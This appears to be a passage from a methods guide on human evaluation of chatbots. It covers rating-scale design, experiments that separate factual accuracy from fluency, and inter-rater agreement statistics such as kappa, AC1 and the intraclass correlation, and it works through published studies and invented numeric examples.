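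An evaluator could take 40 questions, each with its snippet and conversation, and write four responses to each: smooth and correct, awkward and correct, smooth and wrong, and awkward and wrong. The wrong versions should change only one fact. The awkward versions should keep the facts, stay understandable and be about as long as the smooth ones, because length can affect ratings. The evaluator should also avoid hedges, since "parking might be $25" makes a different claim from "parking is $25".

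The evaluator then divides the 160 responses into four lists. Each list contains every question once and ten responses of each type. Each rater works through one list, so nobody can compare two versions of an answer, and a severe rater lowers the averages for all four types about equally. With three raters per list, the accuracy task needs 12 people and the appropriateness task another 12, for 960 ratings in total. Suppose these are the averages.

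| Response | Accuracy task | Appropriateness task |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, correct | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Awkward, correct | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Smooth, wrong | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Awkward, wrong | 1.4 | 2.1 |

In the accuracy task, a correct fact adds (4.7 + 4.3) / 2 − (2.0 + 1.4) / 2 = 2.8 points. Smooth wording should add nothing, but it adds (4.7 + 2.0) / 2 − (4.3 + 1.4) / 2 = 0.5 points, so the accuracy raters are giving some credit for style. In the appropriateness task, smooth wording adds 2.4 points and a correct fact only 0.1, so the appropriateness raters have kept the two qualities apart.

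The evaluator can check how precise this half-point estimate is by calculating the effect of wording separately for each of the 40 questions. If these effects have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of their average is 0.8 / √40 = 0.13, and the true effect probably lies between about 0.25 and 0.75.

Real systems differ less in wording than these deliberately smooth and awkward versions do. If two systems differ a fifth as much, the bias in their accuracy scores might be about 0.1 points. That would not matter when comparing a system that makes up prices with one that does not, but it could reverse the ranking of systems as close together as the DSTC9 finalists.

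Smooth wording adds 0.4 points to the ratings of correct answers and 0.6 to those of wrong ones. A much larger effect on wrong answers would suggest that raters overlook errors in smooth text, while similar effects would suggest that they are simply rewarding good writing. The difference of 0.2 points is too small to show which explanation is right.

The test so far has been easy for the appropriateness raters, because a parking charge of $15 looks as plausible as one of $25. They may still mark down a claim they know is false, as LaMDA's instructions for sensibleness required. The evaluator can add ten questions whose wrong answers contradict common knowledge, such as one that places the Boston hotel next to the Eiffel Tower. If those answers lose points for appropriateness, the evaluator could instruct raters to assume that all the chatbot's claims about the hotel are true. Raters should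 still penalize a response that contradicts the conversation, for example by naming a different city from the one the user gave.

Adding two groups of 12 raters would separate the effects of the two changes that Novikova and colleagues made together. Both groups see the snippet, but one rates only appropriateness and the other rates both accuracy and appropriateness. Comparing the first group with the original appropriateness raters, who did not see the snippet, shows the effect of hiding it. Comparing the two new groups shows the effect of asking one person for both scores. This takes another 1,440 ratings. If only asking for both scores makes a difference, the evaluator can leave the snippet on the screen as long as different people rate accuracy and appropriateness.

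## Choosing the scale and the wording of its points

Raters who judge accuracy and appropriateness separately still have to turn each judgment into a number, and two raters can do this differently. How much this matters depends on the scale and the wording of its points.

### What an average assumes

Averaging five-point ratings assumes that raters mean the same thing by a 3 and that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5.

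In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to read an article, a question about it and an answer, usually from a language model. The workers judged whether the answer was complete or was missing minor, major or all relevant information, and explained each choice. In one case, several workers pointed to the same missing sentences, but some called the omission minor and others major.

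To estimate the spacing between the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 convert each label and its explanation into a score from 0 to 100, with "complete" fixed at 100 and "missing all" at 0. "Missing minor" averaged 78.6 and "missing major" 50.9, compared with 66.7 and 33.3 if the steps were equal. These distances partly reflect the scoring rules, which required a deduction of 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one. The choice of spacing can change which system ranks higher. Suppose half of one system's answers are complete and half miss everything, while all of another's miss major information. The first system averages 50 with either spacing, but the second averages 33.3 with equal steps and 50.9 with the estimated ones.

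Comparing the share of responses at or above each point shows whether one system's lead depends on the spacing between points. A system that leads at every point has the higher average however unequal the steps are. In this study, 81% of the labels for GPT-4's answers were "complete", 89% were at least "missing minor" and 92% were at least "missing major". The figures for two human experts were 70%, 81% and 89%, so GPT-4's lead does not depend on the spacing.

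### Ratings that bunch together

The same results show a *ceiling effect*, in which so many responses get the top mark that the scale can no longer distinguish between them. An older model, text-davinci-003, got "complete" 77% of the time, only four percentage points less than GPT-4. Two complete answers got the same label even if one was clearer. When most responses deserve the top mark, the evaluator needs harder questions or a more demanding top point, because extra raters do not help.

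According to earlier research cited in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019), some raters cause the opposite problem by avoiding the ends of the scale. A rater who never uses 1 or 5 has only three points left, so a perfect answer and one with a small slip both get a 4, and a perfect answer scores only two points above one with an invented price, instead of four. The AFAS support staff, however, mostly chose 1 or 5.

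### Other ways to ask

The evaluator can avoid some of these problems by asking for something other than a number from 1 to 5. The last column shows how many judgments one rater makes to assess four systems' responses to the same question on one quality.

| Method | What the rater does | What the evaluator gets | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | Chooses a number from 1 to 5 | An average score | 4 |
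| Slider | Sets a mark between 0 and 100 | An average score in finer steps | 4 |
| Magnitude estimation | Gives each response a number relative to a reference response, often set at 100 | A score relative to the reference | 4 |
| Ranking | Puts the responses in order | An order without distances | 1 ordering of 4 |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two responses | A share of wins | 6 for all pairs |
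| Yes-or-no labels | Marks whether each specific behavior occurs | The rate of each behavior | 4 per behavior |

A slider lets raters express small differences, but one rater's 70 may be another's 85. Finer scales may not help in checking model judges either. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Human and model scores matched best on the 0-to-5 scale. Because the raters could use fractions on every scale, the study tested the range of numbers rather than how many points to offer.

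Ranking and pairwise choice remove the effect of rater severity, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same response. But neither method shows whether the preferred response is good. Pairwise choice also wastes many accuracy judgments on ties, as in Kim and colleagues' 2020 study.

### Magnitude estimation against a rating scale

Santhanam and Shaikh compared four of these designs on 50 Reddit conversations, each with responses from three chatbots. Forty Mechanical Turk workers in each condition judged readability and coherence. One group used a scale from 1 to 6, and another ranked the responses. The other two used magnitude estimation, with a human-written response as the reference. One of these groups always had a reference value of 100, and the other had a different value each time, set by an automatic formula.

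The researchers measured reliability as consistency and as absolute agreement, each with a perfect score of 1. Consistency ignores whether some workers rate more harshly than others, while absolute agreement requires workers to give the same numbers.

| | Six-point scale | Reference set at 100 | Reference set by formula | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, consistency | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
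| Readability, agreement | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, consistency | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Coherence, agreement | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between the two qualities | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Average minutes for the task | 33 | 42.8 | 43 | 32.5 |

The paper concludes that the rating scale was the least reliable on both measures, but its figures support this only for absolute agreement. On consistency, the scale tied with ranking for readability and came second for coherence.

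Even the result for absolute agreement may be partly an artifact. After the researchers normalized the magnitude estimates, the two measures of reliability, absolute agreement and consistency, were identical. This suggests that normalizing removed differences in how severely people rated, which remained in the six-point ratings. Consistency is therefore the fairer comparison. By that measure, a reference fixed at 100 still did best, although its highest figure, 0.95, did not reach the paper's threshold for statistical significance. A reference set by formula had no clear advantage over the rating scale.

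Magnitude estimation has a more serious drawback for an evaluation that needs two separate scores. Readability and coherence were almost unrelated on the six-point scale but strongly correlated under magnitude estimation. All the groups judged the same responses, so a real link between the two qualities cannot explain the difference. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that workers kept both scores close to the reference number. If accuracy and appropriateness raters did the same, their scores could be correlated even if a separate group did each task. Magnitude estimation also took about 30% longer than the rating scale.

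### Yes-or-no labels for specific behaviors

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) introduced ABC-Eval in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. Raters using this method mark whether each chatbot turn shows a specific behavior, such as contradicting a known fact or ignoring the user. The researchers tested it on 400 conversations between students and four chatbots of the time. The conversations averaged about 30 turns, counting both sides.

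Trained annotators then applied 40 labels to every conversation. Sixteen were yes-or-no labels for behaviors. The other 24 covered eight qualities, such as relevance and informativeness, each measured in three ways: a 1-to-5 rating of every turn, a 1-to-5 rating of the whole conversation, and a choice between two whole conversations.

Finch and colleagues measured sensitivity by counting how many of the six pairs of chatbots each label could separate at the 5% significance level. The table gives the total of these counts for each method.

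| | Yes-or-no labels | Turn ratings | Conversation ratings | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Chatbot pairs separated | 53 of 96 | 26 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Share | 55% | 54% | 38% | 13% |
| Median minutes for all labels | 25.6 | 19.9 | 2.8 | 4.4 per pair |

The yes-or-no labels were no more sensitive overall than turn ratings, but some labels were much more sensitive than others. The label for contradicting a fact separated all six pairs of chatbots. Informativeness, the closest to that label of the eight rated qualities, separated four pairs with turn ratings, two with conversation ratings and one with pairwise choice. The labels had no advantage over turn ratings for relevance. "Irrelevant" and "ignores the user" separated two pairs each, while turn ratings of relevance separated three. The label for insults and other antisocial behavior separated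 no pairs, because the chatbots hardly ever behaved that way.

The table probably overstates the sensitivity of the yes-or-no labels. The statistical test for them treats turns as independent, although a chatbot that misunderstands a topic may repeat its mistake several times in the same conversation.

A second annotator labeled 100 of the conversations so that the researchers could measure agreement. Agreement was higher for most yes-or-no labels than for most ratings or comparisons. However, the researchers had refined the behavior definitions over several pilots and trained annotators on them with feedback, while they took the definitions of the eight qualities unchanged from an earlier survey. Agreement on ratings might have been higher with the same preparation.

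The pilots also showed that raters agreed more when each task had fewer labels. Agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.49 after the researchers split tasks of four to nine labels into tasks of one to four. Some of the increase came from a change of annotators, but agreement among those with graduate-level education still rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

The researchers tested distinctness by checking whether each label helped predict the students' own ratings of the conversations once the other labels were known. Most of the important yes-or-no labels and many ratings of individual turns did, but judgments of whole conversations overlapped more. Labels for factual knowledge predicted the students' ratings poorly, even though they distinguished well between the chatbots. As in the WikiChat study, users' overall ratings were a poor guide to accuracy.

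The full set of 16 yes-or-no labels is expensive, but few evaluations need all of them. Workers who labeled correct and incorrect use of facts were paid $1.96 per conversation, which covers about six minutes of work at the target rate of $20 an hour. Labeling 400 conversations once for facts would cost $784, compared with about $3,400 for all the behaviors.

### Where the two studies differ

Santhanam and Shaikh found that ranking was about as consistent as rating, while Finch and colleagues found that pairwise choice was by far the least sensitive method. These findings about relative judgments seem to conflict, but ranking a few short responses is much easier than comparing two conversations of 30 turns, where a rater has to remember which chatbot made which mistakes. A method can also be reliable without being sensitive, because raters can agree closely that two chatbots are equally good.

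Neither study tested both yes-or-no labels and magnitude estimation, so they don't show which is better. Annotators in ABC-Eval read each conversation from the beginning, so its results for turn ratings may not hold when evaluators rate single responses.

### What newer chatbots change

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, chose a different scale for each quality they measured after running two pilot studies. Annotators compared responses from GPT-5 and other models with responses by professional scriptwriters. They rated similarity of content on a five-point scale and similarity of style on a three-point scale, and judged whether the response was a reasonable continuation with a yes or no. Pilot participants had found five points confusing for style. They had also struggled to say which of two reasonable responses was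 more reasonable, because they saw reasonableness as something a response either has or lacks.

The yes-or-no question hardly distinguished the models, since nearly all of them usually gave reasonable responses. Agreement between annotators across the study was modest, with an average kappa of 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

Other recent results on pairwise choice are mixed. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, kappa between pairs of raters was 0.38 to 0.51 for a yes-or-no label but only −0.02 to 0.23 for choosing the better response. With only three raters, one person with unusual preferences could have lowered agreement considerably. *HEART* (2026), which had 15 annotators compare emotional-support responses in pairs, reports a kappa of 0.67 for responses written by people.

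A general yes-or-no question such as "Is this response reasonable?" is therefore a poor way to compare strong chatbots, even if raters easily agree on the answer. A question about a specific error works better if the chatbots still make that error at different rates.

### Six guidelines for the same qualities

Different instructions can also lead raters to interpret the same five points differently. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had six pairs of researchers write separate guidelines for scoring chatbot responses from 1 to 5. Every pair started with the same short definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness.

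The researchers scored 50 responses at a time, then met for 30 minutes to discuss their disagreements. Two pairs scored the same responses again after each discussion until their average kappa reached 0.7. The other four pairs moved on to new responses each time and never reached that level. When the first two pairs scored a second set of responses, their agreement fell at first, which suggests that some of their rules had resolved particular cases without clarifying what the scale meant in general.

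Crowd workers then applied the finished guidelines to 400 responses. The table shows the average kappa for the four guidelines, calculated from pairs that used new responses each time.

| | Same guideline | Different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The choice of guideline made little difference to appropriateness scores, perhaps because all the groups had asked whether the response made sense in the conversation. For information content, Group 3 counted new pieces of information, while Group 4 also gave credit for making sense and staying on topic. As a result, GPT-3 scored highest of nine chatbots for information content under Group 4's guideline and tied for lowest under Group 3's. It came first for appropriateness under all four guidelines.

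Differences like these can make published scores misleading. The answer "Parking there is $25 per day" would get a high score for information content from Group 1, which asked how specific a response was, but it could not get a 5 from Group 2, which required at least four sentences for that score.

Group 4's workers agreed most on information content (0.54) and humanlikeness (0.56), but their guideline was not necessarily the best. It based all the scores largely on whether the response made sense, related to the conversation and added something new. Under this guideline, one version of the chatbot BlenderBot 2 scored 2.7 for appropriateness, 2.2 for information content and 2.4 for humanlikeness. Under Group 3's guideline, the same version scored 2.7, 2.9 and 4.6. Group 4's workers probably agreed partly because they were scoring much the same thing three times. Their guideline also gave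 no rule for when a response should get a 3 for appropriateness.

Giving an example for every point on the scale did not guarantee agreement. Group 3's guideline did this, while Group 5's only listed features that should raise or lower a score, but kappa for appropriateness was 0.38 with both. Adding examples to a given guideline may still help, but this study did not test that.

### The wording of the question

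Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, found that rewording a question could greatly change agreement. They first asked crowd workers "How specific is the response to some context?" and got a kappa of 0.12. They suspected that the question was too hard to understand, so in a second survey they asked "How common is the response?" and kappa rose to 0.31.

The researchers also improved the description and the examples, so the new wording may not explain all of the improvement. The two questions also differ in meaning. "Parking is free on Sundays" is specific to a conversation about parking, but it is also something hotels commonly say. A high score for "common" is usually bad, so the evaluator has to reverse it before combining it with other scores.

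Changing a question to a yes-or-no format did not always help. The first survey asked how much background information a reader needed to understand the conversation, and agreement was close to zero. The second asked "Does the context make sense?", and workers either agreed almost perfectly or hardly at all. This may be because each worker answered the question for only ten conversations. If one worker says yes to all ten and another says yes to nine, they agree on nine of the ten, but kappa is 0 because that much agreement is expected by chance.

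Evaluators can compare two wordings by having two separate groups of workers rate the same responses, each group using one wording. They should include some responses whose correct scores are clear, because a wording can raise agreement among workers by making the question easier but less relevant.

### A five-point accuracy scale

The following scale is for the invented Boston hotel. The snippet reads "Parking costs $25 per day. The garage closes at midnight. The maximum vehicle height is 6 feet." The evaluator has listed the price and the height limit as key facts, and all others are minor.

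| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets a key fact wrong and no key fact right | "Parking is $15 per day." |
| 2 | Gets one key fact wrong but another right | "Parking is $25 per day, and vans up to 7 feet tall will fit." |
| 3 | Gets no key fact wrong but contradicts the snippet on a minor fact | "Parking is $25 per day, and the garage closes at 11 p.m." |
| 4 | Contradicts nothing but adds a minor detail that is not in the snippet | "Parking is $25 per day, and the garage is next to the lobby." |
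| 5 | States only facts that are in the snippet | "Parking is $25 per day, and the garage closes at midnight." |

The instructions also need four rules:

- A claim about price or vehicle height counts as wrong if the snippet contradicts it or does not mention it. An invented discount is therefore a key error.
- An omission counts as an error only if it makes the response misleading.
- Awkward wording does not affect the score.
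- A response with no facts to check gets a separate label instead of a number.

These descriptions help raters give the same score for the same reason, but they do not make the steps between scores equal. If ten of a system's 100 responses get a 1 and the rest get a 5, its average is 4.6, the same as for a system with 40 responses at 4 and 60 at 5. The first system misinforms ten guests about something important, while the second only adds minor, unconfirmed details. The evaluator should report how many responses got each score as well as the average.

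The scale also lets a response with the wrong price rise from a 1 to a 2 by adding the correct height limit. An evaluator who finds this unacceptable can merge the two lowest points.

Once the descriptions are this precise, the evaluator can ask yes-or-no questions instead of asking for a number. The rater says whether the response gets any key fact wrong, gets any key fact right, contradicts the snippet on a minor fact, or adds a minor detail. A program can calculate the score from the answers. This takes a few more clicks but little more reading, and the evaluator can change the scoring rule later without paying for new ratings.

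Labeling each claim separately is better still when responses contain many facts, or when developers need to know which fact was wrong. It also helps when most responses would get a 5, because the evaluator can track how often one rare but serious error occurs. The five-point scale is more practical when responses are short and the budget allows only one judgment per response.

Appropriateness is harder to break into yes-or-no questions, because a response can be slightly or very awkward. Group 1's guideline in the study by Lee and colleagues usefully describes the upper points. A 5 fits the conversation perfectly, a 4 makes sense but is a bit strange or unexpected, and a 3 makes sense only under a strained interpretation. In the parking conversation, "Parking there is $25 per day" would get a 5 and "The daily parking tariff is $25" might get a 4. "Twenty-five" could get a 3, since the user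 has to guess that it means dollars per day.

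## Measuring agreement between raters

Raters who share a clear five-point scale still score some responses differently. Evaluators usually summarize how closely the scores match in a single coefficient. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that agreement in the same dataset can be labeled anywhere from poor to almost perfect, depending on the coefficient. A researcher who wants to defend a rating method could therefore pick the coefficient that makes agreement look best.

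### Agreement on labels

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases in which two raters chose the same label. With more than two raters, the evaluator averages over all pairs. If three raters score a response 5, 4 and 4, one of the three pairs matches, so agreement on that response is 1/3.

Some matches are luck. Two raters who toss coins to choose between "good" and "bad" will match half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

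κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the responses. Kappa is therefore the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. Cohen's kappa is for two identifiable raters. Crowd ratings come from many people, so evaluators often use *Fleiss' kappa*, which estimates label rates from all raters' pooled labels and requires the same number of ratings for every response.

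Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost all the responses deserve the same label. Suppose two raters judge 100 responses. Both call 90 of them good, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater calling five of those good. Percent agreement is 0.90. Each rater used "good" 95 times, so Pe = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05, which means the raters agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

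The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed *AC1* for such cases. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

Pe = Σ πk(1 − πk) / (K − 1)

K is the number of labels, and πk is the share of all ratings that used label k. In the example, Pe is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this chance term can never exceed 0.5. Its maximum on a five-point scale is 0.2, whereas kappa's chance term can come close to 1.

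Two variations on the example, in which the raters again split on ten responses, make the difference clearer.

| Both say good | Both say bad | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Statisticians call the first row a paradox, but kappa correctly shows that the raters agreed about as often as they would by chance. If each rater had marked a random 5% of the 100 responses as bad, they would have disagreed on 9.5 of them on average and both marked the same response as bad 0.25 times. The actual counts are almost exactly these, so a "bad" from either rater is no evidence that the response is bad. AC1 reflects the fact that a second rater would usually give the same label as the first.

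An evaluator looking for faulty responses should worry about the first row, whatever its AC1, because the two raters never agree that a response is bad. In the second row, when one rater says "bad", the other agrees half the time. AC1 is slightly lower there, even though those raters show some ability to find bad responses. Publishing the counts is safest, because readers can calculate either coefficient from them.

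In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of model judges, human annotators answered yes-or-no questions about responses. They said yes to "Complete" only 11.8% of the time. On this question, kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85, although both correspond to the same raw agreement of about 88%.

### Near misses on a five-point scale

Plain kappa and AC1 treat a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* counts larger gaps as worse:

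κw = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by luck)

The penalty is either the distance between the two scores or its square. With squares, the penalty for a 1 against a 5 is 16 times the penalty for a 4 against a 5.

*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form, 1 − Do/De, where Do is the disagreement within responses and De is the disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which makes it convenient for crowd work. The user can choose a distance suited to unordered labels, ranks or numbers.

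*AC2* extends AC1 in a similar way. An exact match gets a credit of 1, the largest possible gap gets 0, and gaps in between get partial credit. Po becomes the average credit, and Pe = T × Σ πk(1 − πk) / (K(K − 1)), where T is the sum of the credits for all K² pairs of scores.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. Let S be the variance between responses, R the variance due to rater severity, and E everything else. Evaluators use three main versions for single ratings:

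- **Agreement:** S / (S + R + E). Severity counts as error.
- **Consistency:** S / (S + E). Severity is ignored.
- **One-way:** S / (S + W), where W is all the variation among ratings of the same response, whatever its cause.

Suppose rater A scores five responses 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and rater B scores the same responses 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. B is always one point harsher. All the coefficients below describe these ten ratings.

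| Coefficient | Question | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often are the scores identical? | 0.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | How much better than luck is that? | −0.25 |
| Weighted kappa (squares) | How much closer are the scores than luck would put them? | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squares) | The same, if raters are interchangeable | 0.65 |
| AC2 (squares) | The same, with a chance term that shrinks when scores bunch together | 0.78 |
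| ICC, one-way | What share of the variation comes from the responses, if all other variation is error? | 0.68 |
| ICC, agreement | The same, with severity estimated separately but still counted as error | 0.72 |
| ICC, consistency | The same, ignoring severity | 1.00 |

The right choice depends on how the evaluator will use the scores. If A and B both rate every system, B's harshness lowers every system's score equally, so consistency is what matters. If B rates only some of the systems, B's harshness lowers only those systems' scores, so it has to count as error.

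### Three values without a formula

In their customer-review study, Zhao and colleagues report agreement of 0.73 for appropriateness, 0.75 for aspect accuracy (relevance and usefulness) and 0.62 for sentiment accuracy. Three workers scored each response in a sample of 240 conversations. Zhao and colleagues call the coefficient "Gwet's gamma" but do not specify whether it is AC1 or AC2, or which weights they used.

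The paper does not specify which agreement coefficient it reports, and the possible coefficients imply very different levels of agreement. If it is AC1, the chance term lies between 0 and 0.2, so two workers gave exactly the same score in 73% to 78% of cases for appropriateness, 75% to 80% for aspect accuracy and 62% to 70% for sentiment. If it is AC2 with squared distances, the value for appropriateness implies that the squared gap between two workers' scores averaged at least 1.1, so they could have differed by a point nearly every time.

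The lower value for sentiment may reflect how widely its scores varied rather than worse judgment by workers. Appropriateness scores were clustered near the top, averaging between 4.40 and 4.70 for all but one kind of response, while sentiment averages ranged from 3.13 to 4.50. Agreement on a very common score raises AC1 more than it raises kappa.

To see how much this could matter, suppose 65% of appropriateness scores were 5s, 15% were 4s, 8% were 3s, 6% were 2s and 6% were 1s, and that the sentiment shares, in the same order, were 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%. These invented figures roughly reproduce the published averages. If the reported values are AC1, kappa would be 0.56 for appropriateness and 0.58 for sentiment, so the apparent gap would disappear.

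In a clearer example from the same paper, workers checked the dataset itself and found 81.9% of the users' questions and 96.8% of the responses valid. The Gwet values were nearly equal, at 0.94 and 0.95, but kappa was about 0.85 for the questions and 0.24 for the responses, assuming individual workers said "valid" at those same rates. The 0.24 depends heavily on that assumption, and would rise to 0.52 if workers had called 5% of responses invalid instead of 3.2%. Even so, the workers were probably much better at spotting a bad question than a bad response, which the published coefficients don't show.

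### Eighteen qualities, mostly one impression

Publishing several coefficients for the same ratings makes such problems easier to see. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* does this for the 18 qualities its raters scored. Each rater scored nine conversations about films, drawn at random from a pool of 200, plus a deliberately poor one as a check. After removing seven people, the researchers had 1,053 sets of ratings from the remaining 117, or about five per conversation.

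The table gives six of the qualities. "Accuracy" here refers to the recommendations, because raters had no reference document. The two middle columns come from a model that estimates severity separately and counts it as error.

| Quality | Alpha (ordinal) | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average of about five | One-way ICC, one rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
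| Usefulness | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Humanness | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Of the 18 qualities, accuracy and satisfaction were rated most reliably, and humanness least reliably. Even for accuracy, only 30% of the variation in single ratings came from differences between conversations.

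Scores for thirteen of the qualities fell into three closely correlated groups. One group included satisfaction, trust, and the intentions to use and to buy. Another included control, adaptability and attentiveness. The largest covered competence, including accuracy, usefulness and transparency. The researchers conclude that raters were mostly reporting one overall impression, and recommend asking about fewer qualities. But a real connection between the qualities, known as true halo, would produce the same correlations.

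The remaining five qualities, including humanness and rapport, correlated less strongly with the others. Noise can also produce this result. If raters' errors on two qualities are independent, the correlation between the average ratings cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For humanness and satisfaction, that limit is √(0.41 × 0.69) = 0.53, even if the two qualities are identical. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because novelty was among the five and user control was not, although their ratings were equally reliable (0.59).

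### Does severity explain the zeros?

The last column of the table shows a one-way ICC of 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities. The researchers attribute this to some raters being consistently stricter than others, which hid the differences between conversations. When their other model separated out this severity, those differences became detectable.

This explanation does not fit the study's design. In the other model, the reliability of one rating is S / (S + R + E), with severity (R) in the denominator. In the one-way model, it is S / (S + W). When different people rate each conversation, as ten Hove and colleagues explain, the one-way error term combines severity with everything else, so W = R + E. With random assignment, the two formulas therefore estimate nearly the same number, and severity large enough to reduce one to zero would also lower the other. For accuracy, the one-way figure should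 have been close to 0.30.

Severity does lower the one-way ICC when the same people rate everything. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) derive the result in *Intraclass correlation*. With k raters, the formula no longer estimates S / (S + R + E) but

(S − R/k) / (S + R + E − R/k)

That was not the design here, and even if it had been, it would not produce a zero for accuracy. If conversations account for 30% of the variation and severity accounts for all the rest, the most extreme case possible, the result with five raters is (0.30 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.19.

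Krippendorff's alpha compares the scores that different people gave to the same item, so a strict rater's 3 and a lenient rater's 4 count as disagreement, although the researchers describe alpha as a measure of relative order that discounts severity. In the example with raters A and B, who ranked the responses identically, alpha was 0.65 rather than 1. Hughes (2021) shows in *krippendorffsalpha*, a guide to software for calculating alpha, that alpha with squared distances is the one-way intraclass correlation (ICC). The study used the ordinal version, which should give a similar result on a five-point scale, so its alpha of 0.28 is hard to reconcile with a one-way ICC of 0.00 for the same ratings.

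Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The researchers calculated that the study had an 80% probability of detecting an ICC as low as 0.06.

A failure in fitting the one-way model would explain the pattern better. Programs that estimate variances search for the best-fitting values, and the search can get stuck at zero. This would also account for transparency, whose figures match in both models (0.22 for one rating and 0.60 for the average). The severity explanation requires the same 117 people to differ enormously in strictness on the other 17 qualities but hardly at all on transparency.

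The researchers published their data and code, so anyone can test this by calculating the one-way ICC directly from mean squares:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

B is the mean square between conversations, and W is the mean square within them. A reliability of zero requires B to be no larger than W. With about five ratings per conversation, a reliability of 0.30 implies that B is about 3.2 times W.

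The other columns are still usable, because alpha and the reliability of one rating are consistent with each other. But the study gives no figure for severity, so an evaluator can't use it to determine how much raters differed in strictness.

### How many raters a response needs

Averaging several ratings cancels some of the noise. The *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

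reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At 0.30 per rating, three raters give 0.90 / 1.60 = 0.56. Nine give 0.79, so reaching 0.80 takes ten.

| Reliability of one rating | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (humanness) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.30 (accuracy) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.57 (word similarity) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3 |

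The last row uses a test from *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022), which repeated a well-known exercise in which people score how similar two words are. In each of two rounds, the researchers collected 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Single ratings from the two rounds agreed at 0.574. Averages of 13 agreed at 0.940, and the formula predicts 0.946. Predictions based on only two ratings per pair were also close to the observed results, so a small pilot can be enough to plan the number of raters.

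Wong and Paritosh complain that researchers often average their ratings but report only the reliability of a single rating, which makes the data look less reliable than they are. They recommend reporting both, because the reliability of a single rating describes how well the rating process works, while the reliability of the average describes the scores the researcher uses. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports both, with an alpha of 0.57 for one annotator's grade and an ICC of 0.80 for the panel's mean.

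The formula is for averages, so it does not cover majority votes on yes-or-no labels. For those, Wong and Paritosh suggest repeating the whole rating exercise, or simulating repetitions by resampling the existing data if each item has enough ratings.

It also treats errors that raters share as signal. If confident wording misleads most of them, as it did the crowd in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, adding raters will only make the mistake more consistent.

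The reliability of a score also limits how strongly anything else can correlate with it. A model judge that always gave the true score would correlate with human scores at the square root of their reliability, which is √0.30 = 0.55 for single ratings and √0.56 = 0.75 for averages of three. Two human raters would correlate with each other at only 0.30. A judge that correlates with individual raters better than they correlate with each other is therefore not necessarily better than the average of several raters.

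### Single responses and system averages

Ratings too noisy for judging a single response may still be good enough for comparing two chatbots, because averaging each chatbot's ratings over many responses also reduces the noise.

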